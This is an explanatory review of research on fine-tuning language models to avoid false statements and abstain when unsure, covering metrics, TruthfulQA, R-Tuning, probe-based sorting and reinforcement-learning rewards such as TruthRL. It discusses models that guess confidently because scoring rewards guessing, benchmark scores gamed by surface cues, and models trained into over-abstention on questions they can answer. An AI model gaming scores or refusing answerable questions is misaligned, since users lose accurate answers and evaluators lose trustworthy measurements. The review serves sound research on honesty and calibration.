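# Fine-Tuning Language Models for Truthfulness and Calibrated Abstention: Measured Effects

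## What is being trained, and how is success measured?

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. They answer factual questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, and readers often cannot tell a correct fact from an invented one. Researchers have tried to change this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, so that it makes fewer false statements, replies "I don't know" when it is unsure, or gives confidence levels that match how often its answers are right. Measuring success takes care because a model can avoid every error by never answering.

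### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its parameters (billions of adjustable numbers) determine the probability of each next token. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This objective does not refer to truth. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two ways it can lead to falsehoods. The model may have learned its training text poorly, as when GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. The model may also have learned to repeat false claims that are common in the text. If many people write that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis, that sentence becomes probable, and a model that imitates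 the text better will produce it more often. The paper calls this second kind of error an imitative falsehood.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to a much smaller, chosen set of examples, each pairing a question with the answer the model should learn to reproduce. That answer can be a fact or "I don't know". Someone has to decide beforehand which questions get which kind of answer.

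Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model generates several answers to the same question, a program or a second model gives each one a score, called the reward, and the update makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, developers commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward treats an abstention exactly like an error. A guess with a one-in-twenty chance of being right receives 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" receives 0.

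Experimenters can combine or skip these stages. Damani and colleagues began reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and in one variant they added a short round of SFT on 500 examples first. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, started from "Instruct" models, which their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The "before training" baseline therefore differs between experiments, and a gain over a pretrained model may not carry over to a finished assistant.

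### Accuracy, truthfulness, calibration and abstention

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Lin and colleagues define truthfulness as not asserting anything false, so a model that answers "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Even a badly informed model that is right a tenth of the time is well calibrated if its stated confidence is 10%. Abstention is declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or cannot determine the answer, as opposed to refusing a request because it is harmful.

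A model should abstain when it doesn't know the answer or when the question has no determinable answer. Both cases came up in the construction of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test includes a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The answer is 24.8, and a model that lacks the figure should say so. Jackson, Keating and colleagues rejected a question about how much the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity at a given copper price, because it was ambiguous and no amount of stored knowledge would settle it. False premises and missing information pose the same problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases from its experiments, in which every question has a reference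 answer that the model may or may not be able to produce.

Some tests fall in between. Damani and colleagues took questions that require combining two paragraphs and, for some of them, deleted one or both paragraphs. The altered questions still have answers, but the supplied text no longer contains them, so the model has to notice that information is missing or answer from memory.

To identify cases where the model lacks a fact, researchers need a working definition of what it knows. An and Xu call a question known if the initial model answers it correctly and unknown if it answers incorrectly. Abstaining on a known question is over-abstention. Whether a model that answers correctly in four samples out of ten counts as knowing the answer depends on the cut-off, the prompt and the grader. Training can also change which questions the model answers correctly. An and Xu's scheme has no category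 for an unknown question that the trained model answers correctly, yet the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 48.8% to 59.4% on the dataset they trained it on. In such cases, a better score after training reflects both new correct answers and greater caution.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. Here C, W and A are the three counts, in that order, and N is their sum. Most measures in this literature are ratios of these four numbers.

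On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model gets 40 right and 50 wrong and abstains on 10 before training. After training, it gets 36 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 44. For comparison, the table also includes the original model with answers withheld at random until it abstains as often as the trained one, and a model that always abstains.

| Measure | Formula | Before | After | Withheld at random | Always abstains |
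|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | 40% | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Wrong-answer rate | W / N | 50% | 20% | 31% | 0% |
| Coverage | (C + W) / N | 90% | 56% | 56% | 0% |
| Selective risk | W / (C + W) | 55.6% | 35.7% | 55.6% | undefined |
| Right-minus-wrong score | 100 × (C − W) / N | −10 | 16 | −6 | 0 |

The wrong-answer rate is coverage multiplied by selective risk, so it falls if the model answers less often, if its answers are more reliable, or both. Training added 34 abstentions here. Withholding 34 of the original 90 answers at random would have left about 25 right answers and 31 wrong ones, reducing the wrong-answer rate from 50% to 31%. So 19 points of the 30-point drop require no skill, and only the remaining 11 are evidence that the model has learned which answers to withhold. Selective risk would not change if answers were withheld at random, so its fall from 55.6% to 35.7%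 shows that the training was selective.

If training changed no answers and only withheld some, the 34 withheld answers consisted of 30 wrong ones and 4 right ones. Withholding 34 answers at random would have removed about 15 right ones, give or take two or three. The 4 right answers withheld are the over-abstentions, a tenth of the questions the model used to get right.

A model can lower its selective risk by answering only a few very easy questions, so selective risk should be reported with coverage. A model that always abstains has a wrong-answer rate of zero, but its selective risk is undefined because it has given no answers.

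The right-minus-wrong score combines right and wrong answers into one number, which requires a judgement about how bad an error is. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half. The untrained model in the example scores −10, which is worse than the zero it would have scored by abstaining from every question. When Jackson and colleagues scored 36 models this way in 2025, only three came out above zero. If a wrong answer loses three points instead of one, the trained model also falls below zero, at 36 − 60 = −24. Its score is positive only when the penalty for an error is less than 1.8 times the reward for a right answer. Terven and colleagues vary the reward and penalty with a requested level of confidence, so that at a threshold of 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong answer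 loses 0.85.

All of these counts depend on the grader. Terven and colleagues mark an answer as correct only if it matches a listed reference after normalisation, and they caution that an answer that doesn't match can still be valid but missing from the list. Jackson and colleagues use another language model as the grader and add a fourth category for answers that are accurate but not precise enough.

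### Measuring stated confidence

When a model attaches a probability to each answer, researchers mostly report three further figures, which can lead to sharply different conclusions. In the formulas, q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, ten of them in Damani and colleagues' version, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

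ECE = sum over groups g of (n_g / n) × |acc_g − conf_g|

The Brier score is the mean of (q − y)² over all answers, where q is the model's confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect ranking.

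Before training, the invented model gave 90 answers, 40 of them right. To illustrate the differences, suppose it had stated its confidence in those answers in one of three ways.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.50 |
| 44.4% on every answer | 0 | 0.247 | 0.50 |
| 80% on 40 answers (32 right), 16% on the other 50 (8 right) | 0 | 0.146 | 0.82 |

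A model that always reports its own average accuracy as its confidence has a perfect ECE, but that confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. AUROC detects this problem, but it depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it would stay the same if every score were far too high but in the same order. The Brier score responds to both faults, so an improvement in it does not by itself prove better calibration, as Terven and colleagues note.

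The Brier score is attractive as a training target because a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is p and the model states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The model's choice of q affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

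A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain, by withholding every answer below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the model in the last row would give 32 right answers and 8 wrong ones, a selective risk of 20%. This depends on good ranking, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, and good calibration helps the user choose the threshold. Confidence scores should be compared on the same set of answers, because a model that has already abstained on the hard questions has only easier ones left. Terven and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring all their methods on identical candidate answers before any are withheld.

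### The denominators of "hallucination rate"

Papers and leaderboards often report a "hallucination rate", but the term has no fixed meaning. Many papers use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. Others divide by the number of answers given, which makes it selective risk. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis divide wrong answers by the total of wrong answers, partially correct answers and abstentions. The company's current page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps that formula. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

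For the invented model, which gives no partial answers, this rate is 50 / 60 = 83.3% before training and 20 / 64 = 31.3% after. The same training therefore reduces the "hallucination rate" from 50% to 20%, from 55.6% to 35.7%, or from 83.3% to 31.3%, depending on the definition. The last drop is the largest, partly because abstentions count in the denominator. Withholding the same number of answers at random would lower this rate to about 41%, and always abstaining would lower it to zero.

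These definitions can give very different results for the same models. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. This means GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, and Haiku about 22%. But their selective risk, excluding partial answers, was similar, at roughly 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku. Haiku abstained far more often, but the answers it gave were no more likely to be right.

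The hallucination rate's denominator is easy to misreport. The DeepLearning.AI news item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which cannot be shares of the same total. The company's own denominator is the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly. On that basis, the model answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly, and 54 minus 40 is close to the net score of 13 that the item also reports.

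### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, the best-known truthfulness test, covers only questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 of these questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest made a true but uninformative remark about glass. The best model overall, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-3, because more than half of the questions came from a set that had been filtered to remove those it consistently answered correctly. Larger models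 were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, as one would expect if models learn these falsehoods by imitating human text. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning with objectives other than imitating web text was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making models larger.

Five years later, TruthfulQA is still widely used. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, call it the "de facto benchmark" for whether models reproduce common falsehoods, and note that it appears in standard evaluation suites and public leaderboards. They also recount that Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that simple test-taking heuristics could score well on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question. Lin and colleagues then released a version with two options per question, which their announcement, *New improved multiple choice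 TruthfulQA*, strongly recommends over the old one. In the discussion under *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of the benchmark's authors acknowledged that it contains mistakes, as almost all such benchmarks do, and wrote that the team would do various things differently if it were starting in 2025.

True answers in the two-option version can also be identified better than chance without reading the questions. Namjoo and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, and it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The main reason, according to their project page, also titled *Judging by the Cover*, is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is legitimate, since "no" is often the right reply to a misconception.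 But fine-tuning that makes a model more inclined to hedge and contradict could raise its multiple-choice score without making it more truthful. Namjoo and colleagues have released a reduced set of 476 question pairs on which their classifier does barely better than chance. This set removes the surface cues they tested for, but it doesn't change the free-answer form, where every added "I don't know" counts as true by definition, so a truthfulness score there still needs to be reported with the share of informative answers.

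## How well does it work to teach models to say "I don't know" by example?

The hard part of teaching abstention through SFT is choosing which example questions to answer with "I don't know". One model may know where a minor French architect died while another does not, so a fixed list of "hard" questions that included this one would teach the first model to withhold an answer it knows. Researchers therefore usually test the model before training and base the target answers on the results.

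### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), short for refusal-aware instruction tuning, introduced the version of this approach that most later work uses as a baseline. Its procedure has four steps.

1. The pretrained model answers every training question once.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference. If they match, the question goes into a "certain" set, and otherwise into an "uncertain" set.
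3. The researchers write new target answers. In the main version, called padding, every target keeps the reference answer and adds a question asking whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. In the replacement version, the uncertain questions lose their reference answers and get one of 16 phrases such as "It is impossible to know".
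4. The model trains on these targets for one pass with the usual SFT objective.

Padding still teaches the model facts it did not know, but attaches a warning to them. Replacement leaves those facts out, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues preferred padding.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three open models of the time, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. One training set came from ParaRel, which has short questions about facts such as a person's citizenship, and another came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They trained on 5,575 ParaRel questions and tested on 5,584 others, while the MMLU training and test sets had about 2,400 questions each. The test questions discussed here come from the same subject areas as the training questions.

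The padding version was scored by average precision, which ranks all answers by confidence, computes the share of right answers above each point in the ranking, and averages those shares. The score rewards both knowing more and ranking right answers higher. On ParaRel, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions was at most 0.44 points for any model (94.44 against 94.00 for the largest). On MMLU, it was under one point for the two smaller models and about 17 points for LLaMA-13B (68.87 against 51.93). Most of the 17-point gap seems to reflect a poor baseline, since ordinary fine-tuning scored lower with the 13B model than with the 7B one.

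Training on a mix of five datasets gave equally uneven results. LLaMA-7B gained almost 16 points on HotpotQA, which requires reading several documents before answering, but lost about 10 points on MMLU and 10 on WiCE, which tests whether a passage supports a claim. Averaged over the five datasets, R-Tuning and ordinary fine-tuning tied at 67.5 for this model, while R-Tuning led by about 3 points for the 3B model and about 4 for the 13B model.

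The replacement version is easier to interpret because the model either answers or abstains. Zhang and colleagues report the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those answers. Multiplying the two gives the table's figures, which are shares of all test questions.

| Test set and model | Untrained: right | Ordinary fine-tuning: right / wrong | R-Tuning, replacement: right / wrong / abstained |
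|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 3B | 36% | 61% / 39% | 37% / 8% / 55% |
| ParaRel, 7B | 38% | 64% / 36% | 38% / 6% / 56% |
| ParaRel, 13B | 42% | 67% / 33% | 38% / 6% / 56% |
| MMLU, 3B | 21% | 21% / 79% | 1% / 5% / 94% |
| MMLU, 7B | 27% | 33% / 67% | 4% / 5% / 90% |
| MMLU, 13B | 41% | 43% / 57% | 24% / 18% / 57% |

On ParaRel, R-Tuning cut LLaMA-13B's wrong answers from 58% before fine-tuning to 6%, and lowered its accuracy by only about 3 points. R-Tuning compares less well with ordinary fine-tuning, which raised accuracy on new questions from 42% to 67%, presumably by teaching the model what kind of answer each question calls for. R-Tuning gave 28 points fewer wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning but also 28 points fewer right ones, so the two 13B models tie at 33 on the right-minus-wrong score. On the same score, R-Tuning was 8 points ahead at 3B and 4 points ahead at 7B.

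The trained 13B model's abstentions were clearly not random. On the ParaRel questions it chose to answer, the untrained model had been right 79% of the time, compared with 42% overall. These figures imply that the trained model abstained on about one in six of the questions the untrained model had answered correctly. On MMLU, it abstained on 43% of such questions, though some of the untrained model's correct answers must have been lucky guesses among four options. At 3B, the MMLU result was close to a complete failure. The model had been guessing at chance level before training, which mostly taught it to abstain from everything.

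It is less clear that the model learned the limits of its own knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo also gave less consistent answers to the ParaRel questions that the LLaMA models had missed. So an R-Tuned model could do fairly well by recognising questions about obscure subjects, which most models get wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two changes to the method. In the first, they sampled ten answers to each training question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure, so the sorting needed no reference answers. This did about as well as sorting by correctness, scoring 95.4 against 94.4 on ParaRel for LLaMA-13B, and 66.0 against 68.9 on MMLU. The second change added another round of training after replacement training. In this round, the model could satisfy the objective with either the right answer or an abstention, whichever it already assigned the higher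 probability. LLaMA-13B then answered about 42% of ParaRel questions correctly and 6% incorrectly, which was 4 points more correct answers than with replacement training alone, at almost the same error rate.

### Separating caution from knowledge

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, supplied measures that compare the same model before and after training. The prudence score is the share of questions outside the model's knowledge on which it now declines to answer. The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions it used to answer correctly on which it now declines. The honesty score combines them:

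honesty = ½ × (prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness))

A model that never abstains scores 0% on both prudence and over-conservativeness, and one that always abstains scores 100% on both, so each has an honesty score of 50%. In the worked example above, where training cut wrong answers from 50 to 20 and withheld 4 of 40 right answers, prudence is 40 out of 60, over-conservativeness is 4 out of 40, and honesty is 78%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would give 55%, slightly below the 58% the model had before training. Indiscriminate caution therefore doesn't improve the honesty score, although it does improve the wrong-answer rate. However, the score gives equal weight to answering when the model doesn't know and abstaining when it does, and the right weighting would probably differ between a medical service and a quiz game.

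*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups Yang and colleagues' method with R-Tuning as methods that construct or replace training answers so that they contain abstentions.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues also sorted the training questions by whether the model could answer them correctly, according to An, Lou and colleagues in *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026). Besides SFT, Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For an unknown question, the preferred answer admits ignorance and the rejected one is a wrong guess. An and colleagues also cite the work for the warning that models trained to abstain can end up too cautious or too ready to guess.

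### Why the answers to unfamiliar examples matter

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why such a simple change to the data works. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain many questions whose answers the model never learned in pretraining. The model can't answer these from knowledge, so it learns the general kind of reply they call for. It then falls back on that kind of reply when a user asks something equally unfamiliar. It will invent a specific, confident answer if the unfamiliar training examples had such answers, and abstain if they had "I don't know".

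R-Tuning's examples fit this account. When Zhang and colleagues asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, the ordinarily fine-tuned model answered Lyon instead of Paris, while the model trained on replacement answers said it was impossible to know. Both models correctly said that Lion Air's headquarters are in Jakarta.

On this account, if the sorting step labels a known question as unknown, the model would learn to abstain on similar questions that it can answer. R-Tuning sorts each question by comparing a single answer with the reference, using a fairly crude match, so it missorts questions that the model answers correctly by luck or in unexpected words. Much of the 2026 work tries to fix these sorting errors.

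### Sorting the training questions better

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), by researchers at NAVER Cloud and two Korean universities, replaces the known/unknown split with a score. For each training question they sample five answers from Llama 3.2-3B, changing the demonstration examples in the prompt each time, and a larger model judges whether each answer agrees with the reference. The knowledge score KS is the share that do. Each example then counts in training with the weight

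w = (5 × KS + 1) / 6

so an example the model always gets right has full weight and one it never gets right has a sixth of it. Only when all five answers are wrong does the target contain an abstention, a special "I don't know" token after the reference answer.

The choice of judge matters a great deal. The researchers compared automatic verdicts on 500 answers with those of one human annotator. Exact-match verdicts agreed with the annotator's 63% of the time on one dataset and 71% on another, while the language-model judge's verdicts agreed about 93% of the time on both. On SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, exact matching gave a score of zero to 40% of the training questions, compared with 14% for the model judge. Exact matching would therefore have labeled roughly a quarter of the training questions "I don't know" because of how the model worded its answers.

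They compared the method with R-Tuning and ordinary fine-tuning on SciQ, MedQA (drawn from medical exams), and HaluEval's general questions. In both abstention methods, the trained model gives an answer and may add the token. If a user discards every answer with the token, the published rates imply the following shares of all questions.

| Test set | Training | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Right minus wrong |
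|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.0% | 69.0% | 0% | −38.0 |
| | R-Tuning | 15.1% | 7.3% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
| | Knowledge-weighted | 26.4% | 30.8% | 42.8% | −4.4 |
| MedQA | Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.4% | 79.6% | 0% | −59.2 |
| | R-Tuning | 4.9% | 8.4% | 86.8% | −3.5 |
| | Knowledge-weighted | 14.5% | 39.9% | 45.6% | −25.3 |
| SciQ | Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.7% | 37.3% | 0% | 25.4 |
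| | R-Tuning | 35.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% | 26.6 |
| | Knowledge-weighted | 60.3% | 29.1% | 10.6% | 31.2 |

Knowledge weighting flags far fewer right answers than R-Tuning (3.7% against 44.4% on SciQ), but it also flags far fewer wrong ones (22% against 74%). The researchers' summary score puts knowledge weighting well ahead on all three datasets (11.3 to 2.7 on HaluEval, for instance). That score rises with flagged errors and falls with flagged right answers, but it includes no penalty for unflagged errors. With an equal penalty for those, R-Tuning scores higher on HaluEval and MedQA, where the model is usually wrong and frequent abstention helps, while knowledge weighting scores higher on SciQ. Knowledge weighting therefore seems less cautious, with more trustworthy flags, rather than better across the board.

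The weights explain only part of the improvement. With equal weights but the same five-sample sorting, the model flagged 22% of its right answers on HaluEval, compared with 50% for R-Tuning and 11% for the full method. The sorting also accounts for more than half of the reduction on MedQA and SciQ.

Appending the token also worked better than replacing the whole answer with it. With replacement, the model correctly answered 21% of HaluEval questions, 8% of MedQA and 53% of SciQ, all lower than the unflagged right answers in the table. One reason may be that a model that puts the token at the end writes its answer before deciding whether to flag it. The researchers found that the token's probability stayed near zero until the last part of the response.

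An and colleagues sort the questions by looking inside the model. As a model reads a question, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. An and colleagues had Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answer 10,000 questions from the general-knowledge dataset TriviaQA, then fitted a logistic regression, which they call a probe, to predict from the final layer's hidden state x whether the answer would be right. The probe amounts to a flat boundary between "will get it right" and "will get it wrong", and the distance of a question from the boundary is

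d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where w and b are the fitted weights and offset. A large distance means that the probe is confident. Near the boundary lies what An and colleagues call the gray zone, where known and unknown questions overlap. Among the tenth of questions closest to it, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, hardly better than chance.

An and colleagues' method, GeoDe, applies the probe to the remaining TriviaQA training questions and keeps only the 25% farthest from the boundary. Questions on the "wrong" side get "I don't know" as their target, and the others keep their reference answers. An and colleagues combine two averages into a reliability score out of 100. One measures how completely and accurately the model still answers known questions, and the other measures how completely and accurately it abstains on unknown ones.

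| Training questions | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, single answer | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Probe decides, no filtering | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| GeoDe, farthest 25% | 77.1 | 77.6 |

These scores are for held-out TriviaQA questions. The probe reads the hidden state just before the answer begins. The gains over R-Tuning are consistent but small, at 2.7 and 2.6 points. Replacing R-Tuning's labels with the probe's made Qwen3-8B slightly worse, so that model's gain comes from dropping doubtful questions. When An and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B on the 25% of questions nearest the boundary, its reliability was 73.2.

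The probe may not be essential for this filtering. An and colleagues also tested a version of R-Tuning that samples ten answers per question and keeps only the questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. It scored 76.2 on Qwen3-8B, only 1.4 points behind GeoDe. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but it needs no access to hidden states. GeoDe's score also depends on the share of questions kept, with 6% giving 68.1 and 75% giving 75.4. The chosen share, 25%, scored best of five settings on the same test questions used for the headline result, so that result may slightly overstate GeoDe's performance.

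Even with better sorting, researchers still have to choose how cautious the model should be, and they can adjust this through the mix of training examples. An and colleagues held the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share that kept their answers. With more answered examples, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, especially on TriviaQA and SciQ. Two papers can therefore report very different abstention rates from the same method if they use different mixes.

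### Which training examples carry the effect

General fine-tuning sets contain many thousands of examples, most of which have nothing to do with abstention. Luo and colleagues tried to find the ones that do by using influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. They targeted abstention on 300 held-out queries, mostly questions that nobody can answer or that rest on a false premise, whereas R-Tuning's training questions all have answers.

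The researchers ranked the training examples for four open models, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, by how strongly they should encourage abstention. They then retrained each model after changing either the 2.5% of examples that should most encourage abstention or the 2.5% that should most discourage it. A typical encouraging example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer was a refusal. A discouraging one asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the answer was a confident comparison.

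Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers as abstentions worked much better. OLMo2-7B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 60% when Luo and colleagues rewrote the encouraging group and to 63% when they rewrote the discouraging group. Rewriting randomly chosen examples raised it only to 50%. Rewriting examples to encourage answering made the models abstain less.

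This result fits the mechanism that Kang and colleagues proposed, although the test is indirect because it used unanswerable questions. If a developer only removes a confident answer from the training data, the model still has all the other confident answers to imitate. Replacing that answer with an abstention gives the model an example of abstaining. The result also means that a developer may need to change only a small part of a general training set.

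Some of the extra abstentions were mistaken. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the encouraging examples lowered the share of abstentions that were appropriate from 77% to 71%, and rewriting the discouraging ones lowered it to 68%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The pattern was similar in the other three models, which suggests that most of the added correct abstentions came with a comparable number of mistaken ones. The better group to rewrite depended on the model. For Gemma3-4B, rewriting the encouraging examples raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 42% to 63%, while rewriting the discouraging ones raised it to only 49%, barely more than the 47% from rewriting random examples.

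## What changes when wrong answers are penalised in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the developer decides how much lower to score a wrong answer than an abstention, rather than having to list the questions on which the model should abstain.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the case for such a penalty, starting with why a pretrained model invents facts at all. The argument compares producing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can act as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose this judge faces an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Then, roughly,

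error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of valid and wrong responses to a question and δ measures miscalibration. The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and the pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero. So if the training text gives a model no way to tell the true date from the others, the model will also get dates wrong when it writes them. For facts that follow no pattern, the expected error rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

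A fine-tuned model could avoid these errors by abstaining, but it often doesn't, even when the user invites it to. The open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for the birthday of one of the paper's authors "if you know". OpenAI attributes this largely to scoring. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, even an unlikely guess scores more on average than an abstention. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

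Developers use such tests to choose between models, and the common reward for reasoning models, which Damani and colleagues criticised, uses the same scoring. This is an argument about incentives, and the paper contains no training experiment. If the argument is right, correctness-only reinforcement learning, in which wrong answers and abstentions earn the same reward, will eliminate abstention, and a penalty for errors will restore it.

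### The break-even rule

OpenAI proposes choosing a confidence threshold t and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

An abstention scores zero, so answering improves the expected score only if the probability of being correct, p, exceeds the threshold, t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 (misprinted as 2 in the paper), and 90% needs 9. A penalty of λ points sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ), so rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set it at 50%. Under those rewards, a model should still give an answer that has a 45% chance of being wrong. That risk may be acceptable in a quiz, but it is probably too high for a pharmacy.

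Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number does not change the threshold. The scoring rule of Terven and colleagues multiplies these rewards by 1 − t, so it has the same threshold.

OpenAI also wants each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, as some school exams state their penalties for wrong answers. A single model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores best on some tests, while one that rarely abstains scores best on others.

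### TruthRL

The rule describes the behaviour that earns most on average. During training, though, the model doesn't calculate p. It learns only from how its sampled responses score. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested how close this brings a model to sensible abstention. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that turns each response's reward into an advantage:

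advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a response more probable, a negative one less.

A two-way reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. If a group contains two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer, both receive −1. Their rewards equal the mean, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. A three-way reward, which scores an abstention between a right and a wrong answer, gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1.

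In larger groups, the 50% threshold follows from the mean reward, which is (C − W)/G for C right answers and W wrong ones among G responses. An abstention scores above that mean when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and below it in the opposite case. Wei and colleagues describe every group with an abstention and at least one right answer as discouraging abstention. This is slightly too broad, because a group with an abstention, one right answer and six wrong ones still favours abstaining.

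Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 retrieved web pages, and tested on other CRAG questions. Every version of the model was prompted to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and a larger Llama model graded the answers. The table shows right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as shares of all questions. The last two columns are computed from the published rates.

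| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| SFT on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49.3% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 40.6% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 39.6% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.5% |

The two-way reward removed abstention almost completely, as OpenAI's argument predicts. The three-way reward cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right ones from 48.8% to 56.6%, so the model became both more cautious and more often right. The penalty doesn't explain the extra right answers, since the two-way reward produced even more of them. They probably come from practice at finding answers in the retrieved pages. (Without those pages, accuracy fell slightly instead of rising.)

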